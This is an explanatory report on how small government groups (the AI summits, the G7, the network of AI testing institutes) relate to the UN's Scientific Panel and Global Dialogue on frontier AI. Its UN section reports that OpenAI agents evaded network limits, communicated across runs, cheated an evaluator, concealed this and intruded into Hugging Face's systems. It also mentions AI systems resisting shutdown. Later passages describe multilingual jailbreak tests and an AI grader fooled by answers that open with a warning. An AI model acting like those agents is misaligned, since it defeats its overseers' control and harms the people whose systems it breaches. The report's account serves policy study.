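# Small groups of governments on frontier AI safety, and how they relate to the United Nations process

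## What these groups are and why governments formed them

Since 2023, governments have worked on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through groups that include only some countries. Government offices that test AI models compare their methods in one network. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, wrote a code of conduct for AI companies. Leaders have signed joint declarations, and the United States and China each lead their own groups. The United Nations has also opened a process to all 193 of its member states. It includes a Scientific Panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI. The UN process and the smaller groups have many of the same participants and cover much of the same subject, and governments have not settled how they should relate to each other.

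Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. The phrase entered diplomacy in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as specialised systems that could do similar harm. Because the definition is relative, an agreement on frontier AI covers different models from one year to the next without anyone amending it.

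A small group is a body, process or declaration on AI that only some states belong to or have signed. "Small" refers to the limited membership, so even a declaration with ninety signatories counts. The G7, for example, has seven member governments, and other countries have no right to join. Scholars call cooperation in such groups "minilateral" or "plurilateral". A process is universal if every state has the right to take part, as in the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat and a vote.

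### Four ways in

Some groups admit members by invitation. The British government chose the guests for its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and held a smaller session on safety testing on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten companies took part. China, which had agreed to the main declaration the day before, was not among them.

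Other groups take anyone who signs, or anyone the organisers ask to sign. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026 with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission. Such lists can grow without renegotiation. New Zealand, for example, joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit.

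Membership can also depend on having the right institution. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links AI safety institutes, which are government offices that test advanced AI models. A country without such an office has no one to represent it, so a lack of staff and money is as much a barrier as politics.

The last route is accession to a treaty. A state consents to the treaty's terms, usually after its parliament approves them, and takes on legal duties. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI works this way, unlike any of the summit declarations.

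Those declarations are non-binding, so a signatory that breaks its word faces only political consequences. Their advantage is that governments can agree to them quickly. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that, a few days before the Paris summit of February 2025, officials put the draft statement to member states' ambassadors as a "non-binding instrument" and proposed to clear it by written procedure. A treaty would have taken years. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers had announced that they would work out thresholds at which a model's capabilities pose a "severe" risk, and that they aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds, but because the Seoul commitment was non-binding, no government had broken any law.

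Political declarations, which governments use to record shared aims or fears, also differ from technical standards. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. A standard for evaluation has to specify which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and what to count as a dangerous answer, exactly enough for two laboratories to run the same test and compare results. Most standards are voluntary, as declarations are, but a regulator or a large customer can insist on a standard, which is hard to do with a statement of aims.

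### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain convened the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to the summit's declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and placed a particularly strong responsibility on the companies building the models. They also set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response. The first of these aims led to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an expert panel.

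The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the texts that leaders and ministers signed at the Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and a statement of intent on safety science. These were the same governments that had attended the closed session at Bletchley. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Brazil, China and Ireland were on the Bletchley list but not on this one, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. The Independent reported that China had taken part in the talks but did not sign.

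The ministers were more specific about frontier risk than those at any summit before or since. They described models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. But the agenda was already widening to include innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety.

France then renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave investment the most prominence. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that companies' safety presentations were held in hotels around the city and that the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. He writes as a disappointed participant from the AI safety community, but the agreed text supports his account. Its one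 paragraph on trust and safety praises the earlier summits, then turns to information integrity and transparency.

Counts of the Paris signatories vary. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives 58 countries on the day. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025), dated two days later, gives 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 58 entries for states, two of them for Estonia.

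China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. The American reasons are less certain. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the United States had wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental impact or the United Nations, and notes wide speculation that language on diversity also played a part. The published text left out existential risk but mentioned environmental impact and the UN, and it included a commitment to start the UN's panel and dialogue. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which all took part at Bletchley, are also missing from Digital Watch's list of signatories.

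The United States and the United Kingdom both returned as endorsers at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. By 24 February the summit's declaration had 91 endorsers, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Two of them are organisations, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, so 89 are countries. Of the original Bletchley states, only Nigeria and Türkiye are absent from the list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The full text published with that list is about access to AI, skills, energy and economic growth. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "frontier", "safety" or "risk".

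In a separate set of voluntary commitments, AI companies agreed to publish data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was less satisfied. He said that loss of control and national security had come up constantly in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech and urged countries to build on US technology. Alongside the summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains.

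Over these four summits, the number of countries roughly tripled, while the passages on frontier risk shrank and then disappeared. A change in what governments wanted explains this loss at least as much as the growing number of countries does. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries of very different means agreed on the most detailed risk language of the series (though without China), which is evidence against size as the cause. The French and Indian hosts were trying to attract investors, and the US administration that took office in January 2025 was hostile to regulation. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris audience, "I am not here to talk about AI safety."

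The next summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity through AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", so safety is at least back on the programme. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the Swiss government's delegate for the event. Companies, researchers and civil society can join the preparatory meetings. Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

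### Why governments started small

No government published a full argument for beginning with a few countries. Speed is the plainest of the reasons scattered through the early texts. At Bletchley the signatories called work on frontier risks "especially urgent" because AI was changing so fast and so unpredictably. Five months later the American and British safety institutes signed the first formal partnership of its kind and promised joint red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Singapore and Canada later made similar arrangements with Britain. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes such two-country deals as "the responsive layer of AI safety governance". The UN's Global Dialogue, by contrast, first met in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according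 to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UN, because two agencies that agree to share test data have much less to settle than 193 states do.

Governments also formed small groups because some test results are too sensitive to share widely. If a laboratory finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen, or finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards, the detailed findings are themselves dangerous, and the developer will regard much of the rest as a trade secret. In Seoul, the leaders planned to share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", to promote "appropriate research security practices", and to build their network "among key partners". This wording lets each government decide what to share and with whom.

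Governments also formed small groups because AI developers are concentrated in a few countries. A government has the most power over companies on its own territory, so a few governments together have power over nearly all the leading developers. The closed session at Bletchley was based on "the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI within their countries". Computing power is just as concentrated. According to Nolan, the United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

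This last reason is a poor explanation of the actual membership. The ten companies in the closed session had their headquarters in the United States, Britain or France, so most of the governments in the room hosted none of them. China, which has a large AI industry, was not in the session. Political affinity explains the guest list better. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada notes that organisers pitched part of the Bletchley summit to "like-minded countries", meaning democracies.

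Ó hÉigeartaigh used the failure in Paris to make a different argument for a narrow focus. He argued that combining extreme risks with diversity, social harms and economic growth would dilute all of them, whereas a dedicated channel on the security of the most advanced models could more easily win American support, which any agreement needs. He hoped that a country on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could bring China in, because he saw a race between the leading nations as the most direct way to lose control of advanced AI. The Bletchley governments had likewise presented their cooperation as a beginning and resolved to "broaden it with further countries".

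Since then, both the number of groups and their membership have grown. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. The most recent addition is the Paris call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories affirm a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available.

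| Group | Year | Members or signatories | Legal form | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley; 91 countries and organisations at New Delhi | Non-binding declarations | Agree political aims for AI |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 2023 | 7 countries and the EU | Non-binding principles and code of conduct | Guide companies that develop advanced AI |
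| The Network | 2024 | 9 countries and the EU at launch | Non-binding cooperation between institutes | Develop and compare methods for testing AI models |
| Pax Silica | 2025 | At least 6 countries by February 2026 | Non-binding declaration | Secure supply chains for semiconductors |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 2025 (proposed) | China and the states that join it | Intergovernmental organisation | Cooperate on AI development and governance |
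| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission on 22 September | Non-binding declaration | Press for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body |
| Paris call for AI safety and security | 2026 | Several countries, including Canada | Non-binding declaration | Affirm shared aims for safe and secure advanced AI |

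## What the United Nations has set up

Four AI summits had taken place before the UN's Global Dialogue first met. The General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, and governments took another eleven months to agree how they would work. The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The Security Council, which is much older and smaller than the Dialogue, held its own meeting on frontier AI in September 2026.

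### From an advisory report to a resolution

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed an advisory body on AI in 2023. A year later, its report *Governing AI for Humanity* described gaps in how international efforts on AI represented countries, coordinated with each other and put agreements into practice. The report proposed remedies including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for building expertise, a global fund and a framework for data.

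On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. In its annex on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact, governments decided to set up the panel and the dialogue. The details followed in the UN General Assembly's four-page resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which does not provide for the standards exchange or the fund. The missing exchange is probably the greater loss for frontier AI, because it was the proposal closest to the practical work of testing models.

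Negotiators went through at least four revised drafts. By the fourth, dated 17 July (UN, 2025), they had limited both bodies to the "non-military domain", and the final text keeps that limit. Military and non-military uses of frontier AI are hard to separate, because a model that finds security flaws for a software company can also find them for an army.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have forced a vote but did not, although at the same meeting, according to a UN press release, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. A year later, the United States was much less accommodating about AI.

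### The Scientific Panel

The Panel has 40 members, none of whom can be UN employees. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments. The Secretary-General publishes criteria, invites applications and recommends a list to the General Assembly, which appoints the members. The Secretary-General must consider expertise, the mix of disciplines, the balance of regions and genders, and nominations from governments. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their judgement, and members must continue to do so.

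No more than two members of the Panel may share a nationality or an affiliation, so at most four of the 40 can be American or Chinese, although most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries. The limit protects the Panel from the charge that the big AI powers run it. It probably also reduces the Panel's first-hand knowledge, since a few companies do most of the frontier work and each can supply at most two members.

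The members elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel's staff come from the UN's technology office, the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. They support the Panel on request but do not direct its scientific work, and no UN body reviews or approves the findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Co-Chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and governments can give their views at these briefings. One briefing on the Panel's work took place on 19 June 2026, and a transcript is in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary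 to hear a briefing* (2026).

The Panel has the narrow task of synthesising existing research in an annual report, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and in thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. UN News (2026) calls the role "scientific rather than regulatory". In practice, members may tell governments that safeguards are failing and describe how other industries handle similar problems, but may not tell governments what to adopt.

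The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the Panel undertakes to document disagreements among scientists as well as consensus. The report covers seven fields, including the economy, human rights and child safety, so the control of frontier AI is one subject among many. But the Panel's central warning in the summary is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The Panel adds that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed.

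The Panel was blunter about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," its members wrote, in a passage quoted by the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. This is a modest finding, since few complex technologies come with guarantees. The Panel's stronger evidence is that cases of agents breaking instructions are accumulating, and that some AI systems have resisted attempts to shut them down.

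UN officials drew different lessons from the report. UN News reported that Guterres, who is free to recommend policy, told governments "do not wait". Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technology, said in a UN press release that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, and that elsewhere it can displace workers and widen inequality. Many poorer governments care more about these problems than about losing control of AI, and the Panel has to serve them as well.

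### The brief on AI agents

The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* deals with an incident at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models.

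Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. By loss of control, the Panel means that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down a system that acts on its own. Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions for this: the system has a goal its makers did not intend, it is able to act on that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. In his view, all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is only partly right, because the agents were in training and evaluation at the time, although the intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, was real.

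The Panel concluded that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It reviewed approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but made no recommendations. It noted that AI failures can cross borders and that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It suggested that AI safety may therefore be becoming a matter of "collective security", which is the Security Council's responsibility.

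Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied sharply to the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system worked as its makers had built it to. If developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce few rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. In their view, the Panel shifted the blame from the company to the model. They also object to passages about agents "willingly" making sacrifices for one another, because they regard an agent's written reasoning as plausible text, not evidence of intention. They say liability law already gives governments grounds to act without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe. They also criticise the Panel as opaque.

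Some of this criticism is mistaken. The Panel did discuss civil liability, along with the difficulty of proving causation and the chance of losses too large for one firm to cover. In its press release, it also called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident. A careless company and a misaligned agent can both be part of the explanation, since poor security helps explain how the agents got out but does less to explain why they hid what they had done. The complaint about emphasis is harder to dismiss. By Tucker and colleagues' account, most of the brief is about alignment and technical controls, and a government that read only the Panel's work could easily look for a technical fix before looking for a responsible company.

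### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, universities, civil society groups and international organisations take part. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each session, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The Co-Chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

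The UN General Assembly set up the discussions to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. Its resolution lists seven subjects for them, including safe, secure and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source software and help for countries that lack computing power. The list does not name frontier AI, but discussions of safe, secure and trustworthy AI could cover it.

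The Dialogue cannot make rules. Its first session had no text for governments to adopt, only a summary by the Co-Chairs. The second session has a harder task because its Co-Chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

After an informal launch in New York in September 2025, the first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Co-Chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that they had invited governments and other participants to help chair the thematic discussions. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave an hour of the first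 morning to the Panel's report, two hours to governments and one hour to everyone else.

The Dialogue's Co-Chairs recorded delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) puts the number of participants at over 4,200. The Dialogue drew almost six times as many countries as the Bletchley summit.

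Guterres opened the session with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency (*UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). Governments did not share all four. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a review of the written statements by three international lawyers, found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The lawyers also found very little in the statements about which forum should deal with AI as a risk to peace or security.

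Access to AI, and the ability to set conditions on it, came up repeatedly. The lawyers think this is the area where the Dialogue could produce commitments, because it fits the UN's development work. They may well be right, but such an agreement would do little about the most capable models, so the governments most concerned about frontier risk would still need another forum to address it.

In their 18-page summary, published on 8 September, the Co-Chairs reported calls for investment in computing power, data and skills so that developing countries can help to shape AI as well as use it. Joris de Mooij, a researcher at New York University, writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that protecting children from harm was another recurring theme. He argues that including every country gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes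 it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The Co-Chairs conceded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which make up most of what an agreement would have to settle.

The second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the permanent representatives of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea became its Co-Chairs on 16 October 2026, which gave them less than seven months to prepare. The Panel will present its next annual report at the session.

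### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that September's General Debate, the annual speeches by national leaders in New York, up from five delegations four years earlier. Speakers' concerns included control, accountability and fair access. The count measures attention rather than agreement, since a leader who wants strict controls and one who wants cheaper chips would both be included.

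On 23 September the Security Council held a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. The Council has 15 members, so 178 of the UN's 193 member states have no vote in it. Five members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each can veto a resolution. The Council is also a small group of governments, but it is part of the UN and has far greater legal powers than the other groups.

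Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and South Korea planned another for September 2025. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France used its presidency of the Council to call the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications, easier to obtain in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that frontier AI is therefore a matter of international security within the Council's remit. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister announced that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database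 of health statistics.

Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the fullest account of their requests. All four wanted better information about incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that affect global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company the agents had broken into, went further and suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

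Altman and Amodei also asked for common standards for testing frontier models. Amodei wanted systems to let states assess models' capabilities and verify each other's commitments. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio called for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He named concentration of power, catastrophic misuse and loss of control as three major threats.

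Delangue partly disagreed. He said the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He warned against science-fiction imagery and argued for more open-source tools. All three speakers had business interests at stake. Delangue's company depends on open models, and Altman's and Amodei's companies would have to comply with any testing standard they helped to shape.

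Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were admitting that governments could not rely on them to prevent disaster, and that "they are right" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and to seek a single set of global safety standards there. Britain thus agreed with the appeal to the UN and proposed to respond through another small group. Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI.

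The United States rejected that approach. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. He warned that talks among governments, in the Council or elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In New Delhi in February, he had also opposed centralised oversight. He offered cooperation on best practices, with each government building its own expertise and institutions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. On this view, testing institutes can compare methods, but no international body should tell a country or company what to do with the results.

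China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. This position falls well short of accepting inspections of Chinese laboratories, and China gives up little by taking it while the United States opposes any such oversight.

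Neither Xinhua nor Hürriyet Daily News reported a Russian position. Russia could veto any binding measure in the Security Council, but the American position is already enough to prevent one.

### What the UN process cannot do

The UN process does not test models, has no inspectors and does not bind companies. The Panel's mandate is to analyse "existing research", so it depends on what others discover and choose to publish. Its brief on AI agents used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. If the two companies had disclosed nothing, the Panel could not have demanded their records. A government institute that tests a model before its release could notice dangerous behaviour earlier, if the developer gives it access.

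The Panel also has little money of its own. The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and encouraged states, foundations and companies to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The resolution does not provide for the engineers, computing power or secure premises that a serious evaluation programme needs.

The General Assembly can recommend how governments should regulate AI but cannot compel them. The Security Council can impose legal duties on states, which would then have to enforce them on companies under national law. Imposing such duties for frontier AI would require the consent of the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Without that consent, the incident reports and common tests that the speakers asked for on 23 September depend on voluntary cooperation from governments and companies.

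When governments review the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their current form. By then, the Dialogue will have met twice, and the Panel's first members will still be serving their three-year terms.

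## The network of government AI testing institutes

Several governments have offices that test AI models. Since November 2024, these offices have compared methods through the Network and run three joint exercises. The Network is probably the closest thing to a forum where governments work on the common testing standards that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic requested at the Security Council. Its members have so far agreed on how to measure a model but have not agreed on how much danger to allow.

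### From Seoul to San Francisco

The British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, according to TIME. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of such institutes. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) lists possible forms of cooperation: monitoring harms and incidents, exchanging or jointly building tests and data sets, and setting up shared technical resources.

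Six months later, officials met in San Francisco and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the Network was then called. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul text, but they take part only through the EU. Kenya had not signed that text, but it joined the ministers' broader statement the next day (*Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024, "The World and Japan" Database). Kenya is the only African member (*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, 2025).

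The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members "plan" to work in each area, and qualify each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". At the founding meeting, they also agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

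### What a member joins

The mission statement has no rules for admitting members and does not provide for a secretariat, a budget or legal status. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote in its fact sheet on the launch (2024) that members would discuss governance and structure in San Francisco. The Network did not report in its later announcements what they decided. The ten founders were still the only members in July 2026.

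The Network's members are offices rather than states, and the founding text describes them as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which is loose enough to cover a country that has not set up a dedicated institute. Each member supplies and pays its own people. For one joint exercise, Australia drew on its national science agency, a university institute and three outside organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The Network looks like a standing arrangement between laboratories with no organisation behind it, which makes it cheap to run and easy to leave.

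At the Network's launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated images, sound and text. The money was not for the Network itself, and each funder kept control of its own share. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years. The total comes to about $11 million only if one counts a single year of the Korean and Australian pledges.

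The United States was the first chair. In December 2025 the United Kingdom became "Network Coordinator", a role that the British government describes as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. The British institute has led the drafting of shared guidance and published the Network's news. The public descriptions of the role include no authority over other members.

### Same model, different scores

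The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024 to find out whether three laboratories would get the same score for the same model. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One benchmark, GSM8K, contains school mathematics problems that strong models already found easy, but it was still suitable for comparing the institutes' scores.

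Singapore's first result on GSM8K was 89.9 percent, more than five points below the American one. The Singaporean, British and American teams had all given the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same examples. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long an answer it allowed. After corrections, the scores were 96.2 percent for Singapore, 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States.

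A reading test produced a harder problem because the teams used different prompts. The American team spent more time on its instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. On a 100-point scale, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in the Singaporean one and 73.3 in the British one. The teams had no single error to fix, because each score was a fair result for its prompt. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only the American test. The institutes concluded that testers should agree on their settings in advance and report a range of scores across different prompts.

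*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which the institutes tested whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded safely in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Staff at the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked the answers in languages they knew.

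On average, reviewers judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, by up to 10 or 15 points. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of these prompts. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

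The institutes also had another AI model grade the answers, since human graders are slow and expensive. Its grades differed from the humans' grades on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. They differed most often when the AI judge accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though the answer went on to give the harmful information.

### The third exercise, step by step

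The list of participants in the third exercise, like that of the second, did not include the United States. The other nine members took part. The exercise covered AI agents, and the institutes split the work into two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity. They published their first account in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report.

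For the first strand, the institutes needed tasks that an agent could carry out with tools, such as reading a file or sending money. Few public benchmarks had such tasks, so the institutes adapted several, including some written for chatbots. They changed questions such as "how can I do this" into requests such as "do this for me". The tools were simulated so that no agent could cause real damage. The institutes translated the 156 tasks and 132 tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. This was harder than translating questions because when a translator changed a name in a task, it also had to be changed in the matching tool's code. Some tools stopped working when it wasn't.

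| Member | Fraud and information leaks, apart from grading | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the strand, ran the main tests, wrote the grading guides | – |
| United Kingdom | – | Led the strand, ran tests |
| EU | – | Ran tests |
| Australia | Checked the English grades, proposed new measures | Ran tests |
| France | Supplied tasks, tried another model and another prompt for the AI judge | – |
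| Japan | Checked the English grades | – |
| South Korea | Checked the English grades, varied model size and settings | Analysed results |
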